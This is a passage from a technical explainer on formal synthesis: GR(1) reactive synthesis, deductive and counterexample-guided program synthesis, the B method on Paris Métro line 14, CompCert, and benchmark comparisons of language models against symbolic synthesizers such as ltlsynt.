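| Every step | (r₁ ∧ ¬g₁) → ○r₁ and (r₂ ∧ ¬g₂) → ○r₂ | ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂), g₁ → r₁ and g₂ → r₂ |
| Infinitely often | nothing | ¬r₁ ∨ g₁, and ¬r₂ ∨ g₂ |

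The last row replaces "every request eventually gets a grant". It requires that, infinitely often, client 1 has either no active request or a grant, and the same for client 2. If client 1 makes a request and never gets a grant, r₁ stays on forever and g₁ stays off, so ¬r₁ ∨ g₁ is false from that step on and the arbiter fails its goal. The replacement works only because clients hold their requests. If client 1 dropped its only request before getting a grant, ¬r₁ ∨ g₁ would be true from then on, even though the client never got one.

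### Three nested loops

The solver uses one basic operation. For a set of states S, let Pre(S) be the states from which the system can force the next state into S, meaning that for every input the environment may choose, the system has a permitted output that leads into S. The solver computes one set Zⱼ for each goal qⱼ:

Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [ (qⱼ ∧ Pre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ Pre(X)) ],

where ⋁ᵢ means "for at least one assumption pᵢ" and Zₙ₊₁ stands for Z₁. The symbol μ means the smallest set that satisfies the equation, which the solver finds by starting with no states and adding some in each round. The symbol ν means the largest such set, which it finds by starting with all states and removing some. The Zⱼ are themselves the largest sets that satisfy the equations, so there are three loops, one inside another.

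The innermost loop, over X, finds states where the system can wait without losing. In these states, the assumption pᵢ is false, and the system can keep the play among them until it makes progress. If it never makes progress, pᵢ holds only finitely often, so the environment has broken an assumption and the system still wins.

The middle loop, over Y, tracks progress towards the current goal, qⱼ. Its first round collects the states where qⱼ holds, plus those where the system can wait for it. Each later round adds states from which the system can force the play into an earlier round's set. The system can move to an earlier round only finitely many times, so it either reaches qⱼ or waits forever while the environment violates an assumption.

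The outermost loop ensures that the system can keep repeating the process. If the system can reach q₁ from a state but cannot then reach q₂, the solver removes that state from Z₁. It recomputes until nothing changes, and the remaining states are those from which the system wins.

In the arbiter's game, the four signals have 16 combinations, and eight of them obey the rules about grants. The game has no recurrence assumptions, so the solver uses a single p₁ that is always true, and the waiting term disappears. For the first goal, ¬r₁ ∨ g₁, the middle loop starts with the five states where client 1 is not requesting or has a grant. In the other three states, client 1 is waiting. By assumption it will still be requesting at the next step, so the arbiter can grant the request then, whatever client 2 does. The second round therefore adds all three states. The second goal works the same way, the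 outer loop removes nothing, and the arbiter wins from all eight states.

We can illustrate the waiting term by adding the input a from Kress-Gazit and Torfah's example, forbidding grants while a is off, and assuming □◇a. If client 1 is waiting and a is off, the arbiter cannot force a grant, because the environment may leave a off at the next step too. The innermost loop still keeps this state, because either a comes on and the arbiter issues the grant, or a stays off forever and the assumption fails.

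The solver can extract a controller from the intermediate sets. The controller stores which goal it is pursuing, moves towards that goal through the rounds of the middle loop, and switches to the next goal when it arrives. With two goals this takes one bit of memory, the same as the arbiter needed when it was synthesized with the general LTL method.

### Polynomial in what?

If the game has N states, each of the three loops can run for up to N rounds, which suggests a cubic bound. Bloem and colleagues reduce it by starting each loop from the results of earlier ones instead of from scratch. Their algorithm needs

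O(m · n · N²)

computations of Pre, for m assumptions and n goals. Some recent work, such as *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026), still quotes the older cubic bound.

This bound is polynomial in the number of states N, but N is exponential in the number of signals, so adding one signal doubles N and quadruples the bound. GR(1) therefore reduces synthesis from doubly to singly exponential, but still suffers from the same state explosion as model checking. As in model checking, engineers use decision diagrams so that one computation of Pre handles a whole set of states at once. This often works well, but the diagrams aren't guaranteed to stay small.

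### Monitor variables

GR(1) has no "until" and doesn't allow nested temporal operators, so even □(r₁ → ◇g₁) doesn't fit the form. If clients may withdraw requests, as in the arbiter's original three-line specification, the designer needs another way to express this property.

The usual solution is a monitor variable, an extra bit that remembers something about the past. Let w₁ be true when client 1 has made a request, now or earlier, and has had no grant since. Its initial value is r₁ ∧ ¬g₁, and its transition rule is

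□(○w₁ ↔ ((w₁ ∨ ○r₁) ∧ ¬○g₁)).

The goal is then □◇¬w₁, "infinitely often, client 1 has no open request". Formally, the system controls w₁, but the rule determines its value. Adding a monitor for each of the two clients raises the number of signal combinations from 16 to 64.

The same technique works for any property that a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognize. The designer adds enough bits to number the automaton's states, writes its transitions as transition rules, and requires the run to visit the automaton's marked states infinitely often. Bloem and colleagues explain that their method avoids both exponential steps of LTL synthesis because the user supplies deterministic automata. The game's state space is the product of all these automata, so it can still become very large when there are many of them, even if each is small.

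Some properties stay out of reach however many bits the designer adds. One is "from some point on, g₁ stays off", which no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognize. Another is a separate condition for each client, such as

(□◇r₁ → □◇g₁) ∧ (□◇r₂ → □◇g₂),

under which a client that keeps asking must keep getting grants, whatever the other client does. GR(1) has only one arrow. Putting both requests on its left and both grants on its right gives a weaker specification, since the arbiter could then ignore client 1 as soon as client 2 stopped asking.

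If a specification contains even one guarantee that GR(1) cannot express, the GR(1) algorithm cannot be applied to the specification as a whole. The designer must then weaken that guarantee or use a more general method. Bloem and colleagues considered such properties uncommon in practice, a claim that others could check.

### How many common properties fit

Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected 55 patterns that recur in specifications for verification, such as "p occurs between q and r" and "p leads to q". Maoz and Ringert (2015), in *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns*, tried to translate each one into a deterministic Büchi automaton and then into GR(1), and succeeded for 52. No automaton needed more than eight states, so each of these patterns needs at most three extra bits. Four patterns need one bit, 25 need two and 23 need three.

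The other three patterns have no deterministic Büchi automaton. One requires that, after q, the event s come before p. In the catalogue's formal version, if q occurs but s never does, there must be an occurrence of q after which p never occurs. This is again a "from some point on" property. Of the 555 specifications that Dwyer and colleagues surveyed, only one used this pattern, and none used the other two.

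So GR(1) appears to exclude little of what engineers commonly write. The main weakness of this evidence, which Maoz and Ringert acknowledge, is that the patterns come from specifications for model checking. Engineers who write specifications for synthesis may need different patterns.

Translating a pattern can take doubly exponential time in its length, but each pattern has to be translated only once. Maoz and Ringert stored the results as templates, so a designer who writes "p leads to q" gets the finished rules immediately. They also ran every template through a model checker. This was necessary because one of the translation tools had produced wrong automata for at least three of the 110 formulas they gave it (the 55 patterns and their negations). A second tool supplied correct ones. Without this check after the fact, a synthesizer could have built systems that satisfied the wrong property.

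### The AMBA bus arbiter

The best-known test of GR(1) is a larger version of the two-client arbiter, for a bus described in ARM's AMBA standard. The bus connects up to 16 "masters", devices such as processor cores that start data transfers. Its arbiter must handle single transfers, bursts, and locked transfers that no other master may interrupt. Bloem and colleagues specified it with 4 assumptions and 11 guarantees, several of which stand for one formula per master.

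Most of these formulas were already in GR(1) form. The fairness guarantee has the same shape as the small arbiter's goals. It requires that, for each master, there are infinitely many times when the master either owns the bus or is not requesting it. Other formulas needed monitors. For instance, the rule that nothing may interrupt a locked burst of four transfers became a six-state automaton that counts the transfers.

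Synthesis took a few seconds for 2 masters, about an hour and a half for 10, and 21 hours for 12. Each master adds at least three signals, for its request, its lock and its grant, so going from 10 masters to 12 multiplied the number of signal combinations by at least 64, while the time rose by a factor of about 14. Deciding realizability took only a small part of the time. Most of it went into constructing the strategy, especially reordering the variables of the decision diagrams to keep them small.

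The circuits were much less satisfactory. For one master, the synthesized circuit was about as large as a hand-written one. For 10 masters, it was about a hundred times larger, while the hand-written design had barely grown. The synthesized arbiter serves the masters in rotation, which is also the simplest fair policy, so the extra gates did not improve its behaviour. A winning strategy usually permits several outputs in the same situation. The tool must select one before it can generate gates, and it can easily select one that needs a lot of logic.

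Later work improved on these results. In *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010) rewrote the specification more compactly and reported order-of-magnitude improvements in synthesis time and number of gates. They also synthesized the bus's master and slave components. In *Revisiting the AMBA AHB bus case study*, Filippidis and Murray found that the earlier strategies had exploded in size because the tool did not reorder variables during construction. With reordering on, they synthesized strategies for up to 18 masters, more than the standard allows, from both the original and revised specifications.

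At least some of the growth that Bloem and colleagues measured was therefore due to the wording of the specification and the implementation, not to GR(1) itself. The growth with each master is still awkward, since a human designer writes much the same arbiter for 4 masters as for 12. In *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study*, Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov (2014) instead looked for one component design that works for any number of masters. Their tool found a component with 14 states in about an hour.

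### A robot forklift

In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) built a small forklift with four sensors and three motors that had to carry cargo between stations without hitting obstacles. Its first specification had 7 assumptions and 12 guarantees. The sensor and motor signals took 10 bits, and monitors and other auxiliary variables added 13 more, so over half of the bits were there only to make the specification fit GR(1).

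With 23 bits there are about 8.4 million states. The translated specification had 6 recurrence assumptions and 3 goals, so the worst-case bound of m · n · N² is more than 10¹⁵ computations of Pre. That bound is a very poor predictor here, since the tool decided realizability in 0.2 seconds on a laptop and built a controller with 3,412 states in another 1.8 seconds.

This first controller paused for two seconds after each action. A second version ran continuously, which made the sensor readings less reliable, and it assumed that the forklift would meet at most two obstacles between stations. When the distance sensor flickered near its detection threshold, it reported more than two. This violated the assumption, so the guarantees no longer held, and the forklift drove on without stopping at obstacles. The synthesizer had worked correctly, and a faster algorithm would not have helped.

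### Safety only

Other restrictions make the game simpler still. If a specification contains only safety properties, the system just has to avoid bad states forever, and one loop is enough:

νX. safe ∧ Pre(X).

The solver starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force the play out of the remaining set. With N states, it needs at most about N rounds.

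A safety specification can't express "eventually", so the designer has to set a deadline. "Client 1 gets a grant within k steps" is a safety property, and a counter can monitor it. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015) describes AMBA benchmarks made this way, with different numbers of masters and values of k. Engineers often want deadlines anyway, but the designer now has to know a feasible k. If ten clients can ask at once and the arbiter serves one per step, the last must wait nine steps, and any shorter deadline makes the specification unrealizable. Longer deadlines need larger counters, which add states.

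Safety games also make it easier to check the result. The loop computes a set called the winning region, which is an invariant. To confirm that a controller is safe, a checker only has to establish that the controller starts in this region and never leaves it. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2016) reports that the competition let tools submit the region along with their circuits. The check was inconclusive for 3 of almost 1,000 solutions from the tools that did so, while 14 of about 400 solutions without the region could not be verified. The two groups came from different tools, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it fits the idea that a synthesizer can supply the argument for correctness along with the design.

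The syntactic obligations are a slightly larger class that adds properties that a finite beginning of the run can establish, and Boolean combinations of these with safety properties. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) reports that its translation for this class is faster and that solving the game directly on the decision diagrams speeds up synthesis further.

### Runs that end

LTL over finite traces, or LTLf, keeps all of LTL's operators but applies them to runs that end. *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the synthesis problem as requiring that, for every infinite sequence of inputs, the run has a finite beginning that satisfies the formula. This suits tasks that can be finished, such as delivering one load of cargo, but not an arbiter. Over a finite run, □(r₁ → ◇g₁) requires only that no request is open at the end, and it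 doesn't constrain what the arbiter does after that.

Unlike GR(1), LTLf keeps the doubly exponential worst case, and its practical advantage comes from needing only automata on finite words. The game is also simple, since the system just has to reach an accepting state once:

μY. accepting ∨ Pre(Y).

Early tools such as Syft, from *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017), constructed the whole automaton before solving the game. Duret-Lutz and colleagues' tool solves the game while it constructs the automaton, so it can stop as soon as it has determined the winner. They report that it outperforms existing tools on their own benchmarks. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes such on-the-fly methods as highly effective when the system can see all the inputs.

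*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) takes 1,145 unrealizable specifications derived from the competition's benchmarks and looks for strategies that guarantee as much of each one as possible. Its four methods solved between 1,005 and 1,060 of them within five minutes each. For thirty specifications, the tool ran out of time while still building an automaton, the step in which the double exponential arises.

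## How does program synthesis build a program from a specification?

Reactive synthesis produces systems that respond to inputs forever, but much software takes an input, computes an output and stops. A specification for such a program consists of an input condition P(a), which describes the inputs that the program must handle, and an output condition R(a, z), which relates the output z to the input a. For a sorting program, P(a) is "a is a list", R(a, z) is "z is in ascending order and has the same elements as a", and neither condition includes an algorithm.

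The runs are now finite, but there are usually infinitely many possible inputs and programs, so a synthesizer can't simply build a finite game and solve it. Instead, it can derive the program from a proof, or search a restricted set of programs and check the candidates it finds.

### Reading a program off a proof

Deductive synthesis turns the specification into a theorem:

for every a, if P(a) holds, then there is a z such that R(a, z) holds.

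Cordell Green used an automatic theorem prover in this way in 1969. Manna and Waldinger (1978) explain in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* that the proof has to be constructive, meaning that it must provide a way to find z and not just show that z exists. For example, for every computer program a there is a number z that is 1 if a eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. The proof takes one line, since every program does one or the other. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can compute z from a.

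For the maximum of two integers x and y, the proof that a correct output exists does yield a program. The output z must be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. If x ≥ y, then z = x meets all three conditions, and if x < y, then z = y does. Each case of the proof gives a value for z, so the program is "if x ≥ y then x else y".

Programs that call themselves come from proofs by induction. Manna and Waldinger derive a program div(i, j) that divides an integer i ≥ 0 by an integer j > 0 and drops the remainder. The theorem is that there are a quotient y and a remainder z such that

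i = y·j + z and 0 ≤ z < j.

The derivation goes as follows:

1. Try y = 0. The equation becomes i = z, so the condition on z becomes i < j. If i < j, the output is therefore 0.
2. Try y = y₁ + 1. The equation becomes i = y₁·j + j + z, which is the same as i − j = y₁·j + z. This is the original problem with i − j in place of i.
3. By induction, the proof may assume that div is correct for smaller inputs. Since j > 0, i − j is smaller than i, and it is a permitted input if i ≥ j. In that case y₁ is div(i − j, j), and the output is div(i − j, j) + 1.
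4. Either i < j or i ≥ j, so the proof covers every input.

The resulting program is

div(i, j) = if i < j then 0 else div(i − j, j) + 1.

To divide 7 by 3, the program computes div(4, 3) + 1, then div(1, 3) + 2, and returns 2. The induction also guarantees that the program stops, since i can't keep shrinking by j without falling below j. If the prover records z instead of y, the same proof yields "if i < j then i else rem(i − j, j)", which computes the remainder.

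Deductive synthesis needs no separate verification step because the proof that produces the program also shows that it is correct. *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm* (Manna and Waldinger, 1981) applies this method to a harder problem, finding substitutions that make two expressions identical.

Finding the proof is difficult because many rules apply at each step and most of them lead nowhere. Green's system and others of its time had trouble producing loops and recursion because their logic had no convenient way to express induction. Manna and Waldinger dealt with this by introducing the induction hypothesis only when the prover meets a goal that repeats the original one with different inputs, as in step 2. But their 1978 paper mostly did not address how to direct the proof, and they had not yet implemented the method. A deductive synthesizer has more freedom than a verifier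 because it can choose a program that is easy to prove correct. It still has to prove a theorem, though, and theorem proving was also the laborious part of post hoc verification.

### Sketches and grammars

*What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?* (Caulfield, Rabe and colleagues, 2015) describes a later trend in which the user supplies a hypothesis about the program's form along with the specification, which makes the search space smaller. The hypothesis can be a sketch, a partial program in which the programmer writes the parts that are easy to get right and leaves holes for the synthesizer to fill. Armando Solar-Lezama, who developed this approach, showed that a synthesizer can encode the choice of fillings as a Boolean formula and use a SAT solver to find fillings that work.

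Another way is to supply a grammar. In syntax-guided synthesis, which several research groups proposed as a common format in 2013, a problem consists of a specification, a grammar, and a background theory that fixes the rules for the data, such as integer arithmetic. The synthesizer must find an expression that the grammar generates and that satisfies the specification for every input. Caulfield and colleagues give a grammar of this kind for functions of two integers:

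- A term is x, y, a constant, or "if condition then term else term".
- A condition is "term ≤ term", "condition and condition", or "not condition".

Even this small grammar generates infinitely many expressions, because conditions and terms can contain further terms.

The grammar restricts the form of the program, but a loose specification can still allow unintended programs. Caulfield and colleagues' example requires only that f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x. The maximum satisfies this, but so does a function that returns 10 when both inputs are below 7 and returns their maximum otherwise. The second solution printed in the paper is slightly different and returns 10 whenever at least one input is below 7. An automatic checker would have rejected that version because it returns 10 for the inputs 20 and 3, which violates f(x, y) ≥ x.

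### A search with a checker inside

In counterexample-guided synthesis, a generator looks for a candidate program that is correct on all the inputs collected so far. A checker then looks for an input on which the candidate violates the specification. If it finds one, it adds that input to the collection, and the generator tries again. If it proves that no such input exists, the synthesizer returns the candidate. The checker is typically an SMT solver, a program that extends SAT solving to data such as integers.

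Suppose the goal is again the maximum of x and y, and the sketch is

if a·x + b·y ≥ 0 then x else y,

where the holes a and b can each be −1, 0 or 1. There are nine candidates. The first input in the collection is (3, 5), for which the output should be 5.

| Candidates (a, b) | Output for (3, 5) | Output for (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) | 5 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 3 | 5 |
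| (−1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

Four candidates return 5 for (3, 5). If the generator proposes a = −1 and b = −1, the checker finds the counterexample (5, 3), for which this candidate returns 3 instead of 5. Only a = 1 and b = −1 is correct on both inputs, so the generator next proposes "if x − y ≥ 0 then x else y". The checker proves that this program's output is always at least x, at least y and equal to one of them, and accepts the program.

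Two inputs were enough to choose among the nine candidates, but only the checker proved that the last one is correct for all integers. "Correct by construction" therefore means something weaker here than in deductive synthesis. The generator can propose any number of wrong programs, and the guarantee comes from the checker, which rejects them during the search.

The guarantee is also only as strong as that verifier. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) describes two examples. PolySemist completes sketches of distributed protocols and runs a model checker on its candidates, so it can't return a protocol that the model checker would reject. But the model checker examines protocols with a fixed number of participants, and its result applies only to that number. Cataclyst completes recursive functions on lists and trees. No algorithm can decide the correctness of all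 such functions, so the tool uses a program that searches for counterexamples and accepts a candidate if it finds none, which means a wrong function could in principle get through. In a post hoc verification, its developers used a theorem prover, guided by hand, to check all the functions from their own evaluation and found them all correct.

### How fast the search grows

If each hole has k possible values, a sketch with h holes has kʰ candidates. With three values per hole, 2 holes give 9 candidates, 10 holes give 59,049, and 20 holes give about 3.5 billion. If a hole can hold any 32-bit number, one hole gives 4.3 billion candidates and two give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

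Counterexamples help because each one can eliminate many candidates at once, but how many depends on which counterexample the checker finds. In the example above, the input (−5, 3) would also have refuted the first proposal, but it would have left two candidates instead of one. For an extreme case, suppose a program should return "true" for the input 1234 and "false" for every other input, and the sketch is "x = c" with a single 32-bit hole c. If the generator proposes c = 0, the input 1234 refutes this candidate and every other wrong one, while the input 0 refutes only this candidate. If the checker always returned the proposed value of c as the counterexample, the loop could run for billions of rounds.

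Practical problems can be much easier than that. Egolf and colleagues ran Cataclyst on 42 problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. It solved 41, after an average of about 496 candidates and a maximum of 2,552, and failed on the last after 4,795. However, the problems involve small functions and come from a benchmark set that Cataclyst's developers had used to evaluate it.

### When no program exists

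If there are finitely many candidates and the checker always gives an answer, the synthesizer can try them all, so the problem is decidable. But most grammars generate infinitely many expressions. If one of them is a solution, a systematic search will eventually reach it, but if none is, the search may never end. Caulfield and colleagues proved which combinations of data and grammar still allow an algorithm that always gives the right answer. They distinguish regular tree grammars, which build an expression as a tree of operators, from the more general context-free grammars, which generate it as a string of symbols.

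| Data | Regular tree grammars | Context-free grammars |
|---|---|---|
| Finite domains | decidable | undecidable |
| Bit-vectors with concatenation | undecidable | undecidable |
| Arrays | undecidable | undecidable |
| Uninterpreted functions | undecidable | undecidable |
| A restricted class of uninterpreted functions | decidable | unknown |

An uninterpreted function is assumed only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. An algorithm can decide whether any single expression satisfies a quantifier-free specification in this theory, so the undecidability comes from the infinite choice of expressions. Synthesis is also undecidable for bit-vectors, which are strings of bits such as the contents of a processor register, because concatenation can make them arbitrarily long. This result is more surprising, since computers handle only finitely many bit-vectors. Without concatenation, bit-vectors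 belong in the first row.

*Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple problem with no solution. The goal is the function 2x + 2, but the grammar generates only the expressions 0, 3x, 6x, 9x and so on. A synthesizer that simply lists candidates would run forever. According to *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019), the solvers of the time could not prove that problems like this have no solution. Such proofs have practical uses. For example, one can show that a program is the smallest that meets its specification by proving that no smaller one does.

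Hu and colleagues' method computes the set of all outputs that expressions in the grammar can produce on a finite list of inputs. For the input 1, the example grammar can produce only multiples of 3, but the goal requires 4, so there is no solution. For linear integer arithmetic, with or without "if … then … else", the method always determines whether some expression in the grammar meets the goal on a given finite list of inputs. Their tool proved that 70 of 132 benchmark problems had no solution, including 11 that an earlier tool could not handle.

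Some problems are unrealizable even though no finite list of inputs can show it. Suppose the goal is x², and the grammar generates linear expressions joined by "if … then … else". For any finite list of inputs, some expression gives the right outputs by treating each input as a separate case, but no single expression gives x² for every integer. In reactive synthesis from LTL, the environment always has a winning strategy when the specification is unrealizable, and that strategy shows that no solution exists.

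### Refinement on the Paris Métro

Tools for stepwise refinement have a rule for each construct of the programming language, with side conditions that the designer's step must meet. Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues demonstrate this in *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering* with a program that finds the position i, counting from 0, of the largest element in an array A. The designer first splits the task into an initialization, which sets i to 0 and j to 1, and a loop that runs until j reaches the length of the array.

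The rule for loops requires an invariant, such as "A[i] is the largest of the first j elements." The initialization makes it true because j starts at 1, so there is only one element to compare. In each pass, the loop sets i to j if A[j] is greater than A[i], then adds 1 to j, which makes the invariant true again. When j reaches the length of the array, A[i] is the largest element. The designer also has to show that the loop ends, which it does because j increases with every pass.

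An automatic verifier proves these side conditions one at a time, so the designer learns of a mistake at the step that contains it. A synthesizer can also write some of the statements. In Kodetzki and colleagues' tools, the solver cvc5 can write Java statements, but only basic assignments and mathematical expressions.

The best-known industrial use of refinement is the B method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial devised. Engineers might first model an arbiter abstractly, with a set of waiting clients, and later replace the set with an array of bits. For each replacement, a tool generates proof obligations, statements that someone has to prove before the step counts as correct. Here they would require every operation on the array to correspond to a permitted operation on the set. *Foundations of the B Method* explains that refinement preserves the properties engineers have already proved, including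 safety and termination.

In the 1990s, Matra Transport International used B for the safety-critical software of line 14 of the Paris Métro, the city's first driverless line. Its engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of B models, from which they generated 86,000 lines of Ada code. In *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006), Abrial counted 27,800 proof obligations. The prover handled about 92% of them automatically. People had to guide it through the remaining 2,250 or so, which took about seven person-months.

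The engineers found no bugs in this software after completing the proofs. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* quotes a statement that line 14 had not malfunctioned since it opened in 1998, and CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the software was still in use when the line was extended. CLEARSY develops and distributes the main tool for the B method, so it has an interest in reporting success. There was also no conventionally developed version of the software to compare with. Still, it is unusual for 86,000 lines of code to have no known bugs after more than 25 years.

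In addition to the proofs, Matra protected the line by running the software on what it called a Vital Coded Processor, which adds check codes to the data to detect errors during execution. According to slides by the Réseau d'Ingénierie de la Sureté de fonctionnement (2001), a French network for dependability engineering, the B method covers only sequential code that nothing interrupts, and excludes real-time aspects and system software.

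Engineers on another B project wrote about 101,000 lines of B for the safety-critical parts and 110,000 lines of ordinary code for the rest. The B models produced 23,000 proof obligations, of which the prover handled 83% automatically, leaving about 3,900 for people. The engineers also added 3,000 mathematical rules to help the prover. A wrong rule could let it accept a false statement, so each rule needed a proof too. The prover proved 85% of the rules automatically, leaving about 450 for people.

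### Who checks the synthesizer?

Those added rules again raise the question of whether the tools are sound. The developers can prove the generator correct once, or someone can check each output separately.

The most thorough example of the first approach is CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler is a generator whose specification is the source program, and it must produce machine code that behaves as that program prescribes. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues proved that when CompCert produces machine code for a C program that does nothing the C standard leaves undefined, the machine code does only what the program permits. They wrote the proof in Coq, which mechanically checks every step.

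In *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009), Leroy reports that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compilation algorithms made up 14% of the lines, the formal descriptions of the languages 10%, and the proof 76%.

Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues later tested CompCert along with ordinary compilers (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. If two compilers produce machine code that gives different results for the same program, at least one of the compilers is wrong. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

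Csmith did find errors in CompCert, but in places that the proof did not reach. Some were in the first stage of the compiler, which was not yet part of the proof. Others came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that doesn't exist. The next tool in the chain rejected it. Leroy's team responded by extending the proof to more of the first stage. By early 2011, the version in development was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong machine code, after about six years of processor time. Proving the generator had removed the kinds of bugs that it was supposed to remove.

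The second approach treats the generator as a black box and checks its outputs. Egolf and colleagues did this for two synthesizers that in principle guarantee correctness. The check confirmed all 137 solutions from cvc5, which does syntax-guided synthesis, and 354 of 396 from ltlsynt, which does reactive synthesis. In the other 42 cases, the model checker found no error but ran out of time after ten minutes.

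These 42 cases are the best argument for proving the generator correct. A proof covers every future output, including those too large to check, and adds no work at the time of use. It also avoids leaving a user with a program that is probably correct but that no checker can confirm.

The argument for checking each output is that synthesizers change often. Developers add heuristics, replace solvers and rewrite data structures for speed, and each change can invalidate a proof that the whole tool is correct. A checker can stay the same despite these changes, and it is usually simpler than the synthesizer. Checking also works when nobody could prove anything useful about the generator, as with a language model. Checks also catch real errors, such as the wrong automata that Maoz and Ringert found while preparing their GR(1) templates.

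For synthesizers still under development, checking the output seems the better choice wherever the check finishes in reasonable time. The synthesizer can make the check easier by supplying evidence with its output, such as the numbering that bounded synthesis finds or the winning region of a safety game.

One can also prove the checker correct instead of the generator, as CompCert does for register allocation, the step that decides which variables to keep in the processor's few fastest storage locations. An unproven heuristic proposes an allocation, and a proven checker accepts it only if variables that conflict never share a location. If the heuristic has a bug, CompCert may fail to compile a program, but it won't produce a wrong one.

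## Can language models do the constructing?

In counterexample-guided synthesis, anything that produces candidates can serve as the generator, because the checker rejects the wrong ones. Researchers have trained neural networks for this role in reactive synthesis since at least 2021, and they now also use general-purpose language models. The model writes a circuit from the specification, and the circuit is accepted only if it passes a model checker. If it fails, the user can return the counterexample to the model and ask for a repair.

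A language model's output is not correct by construction, because the way it generates text does not rule out a wrong circuit. Any guarantee comes entirely from checking the circuit against the specification afterwards. The algorithm in a symbolic synthesizer such as ltlsynt guarantees that any circuit it produces is correct, so a later check only guards against bugs in the tool.

### One attempt per specification

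In March 2026, Egolf and colleagues compared language models with symbolic tools, without giving the models any feedback on their mistakes. For reactive synthesis, they used 433 specifications marked as realizable in the 2025 benchmarks of SYNTCOMP, the annual reactive synthesis competition. The symbolic tool ltlsynt had ten minutes per specification on four processor cores. OpenAI's GPT-5 had one attempt per specification at medium reasoning effort, with at most 16,384 tokens (word fragments) of output, including the reasoning it produced before its answer.

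ltlsynt produced 396 circuits, taking 4.6 seconds on average. GPT-5 produced 229 designs that passed the model checker, taking 107 seconds on average. Its other 204 attempts failed in several ways. In 72 cases it used up its tokens before giving an answer, 51 answers had syntax errors, and 40 violated the specification. The model checker ran out of time on the remaining 41.

The output format made a large difference. GPT-5's 229 successes were in SMV, the model checker's input language, in which a design consists of named variables and rules for updating them. It succeeded only 150 times in AIGER, the competition's format, in which a design is a numbered list of logic gates, and 145 of its AIGER answers had syntax errors.

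Egolf and colleagues also tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which could retry until time ran out. Because it had no information about its earlier failures, it often repeated the same wrong answer. The comparison also covered three other kinds of synthesis.

| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive synthesis from LTL | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 229 | 50 |
| Syntax-guided synthesis | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 143 | 96 |
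| Distributed protocols from sketches | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions from sketches | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 41 | 39 |

GPT-5 performed about as well as the symbolic tools on every task except reactive synthesis, possibly because the other tasks mostly ask for short expressions, whereas reactive synthesis requires a complete machine. The protocol solutions, for example, averaged about 70 tokens. In reactive synthesis, GPT-5 still solved three specifications in SMV that no other method solved, while ltlsynt solved 143 that neither language model did. Egolf and colleagues therefore suggest running both kinds of tool in parallel.

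### With counterexamples

Two months later, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues reported the opposite ranking in *Natural Synthesis* (2026). They used all 1,586 specifications from the 2025 competition and two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at their highest reasoning setting. The models wrote in Verilog, a standard hardware description language. For each specification, a model had to supply either a circuit that satisfies it or an environment strategy that defeats every possible system. A model checker tested each answer. If an answer failed, the researchers sent the counterexample back to the model, up to twice.

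| Tool or model | Solved, out of 1,586 |
|---|---|
| ltlsynt, winner in 2025 | 1,297 |
| SemML, runner-up in 2025 | 1,295 |
| GPT-5.5, first attempt | 1,392 |
| GPT-5.5, after one round of counterexamples | 1,449 |
| GPT-5.5, after two rounds | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first attempt | 1,193 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, after one round | 1,311 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, after two rounds | 1,355 |

GPT-5.5 was ahead of both symbolic tools at its first attempt. Gemini overtook them only with the help of counterexamples.

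One of the specifications shows why writing Verilog may help. It describes a detector that watches 27 clients and raises a signal after all of them have reported that they are finished. The detector has to remember which clients have reported, so its state graph has about 134 million states. In Verilog it takes about twenty lines, because a single 27-bit variable can record which clients have reported. A language model can write these lines without constructing the state graph.

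Most of the models' success depended on reasoning tokens. Without any, GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications. It solved 911 with about 1,000 reasoning tokens per specification and 1,287 with about 3,450. The highest setting doubled the tokens to about 6,900 but solved only 105 more, for a total of 1,392.

The symbolic tools and the language models did not have equal resources. In the competition, each tool had an hour and 160 GB of memory per specification. The models ran on their providers' hardware, where a call for one difficult specification took three or four minutes. The test was stricter for the models on unrealizable specifications. They had to prove unrealizability with a strategy that the model checker could test, whereas the competition evaluates solutions only for realizable specifications, according to *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026).

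### Why the two studies disagree

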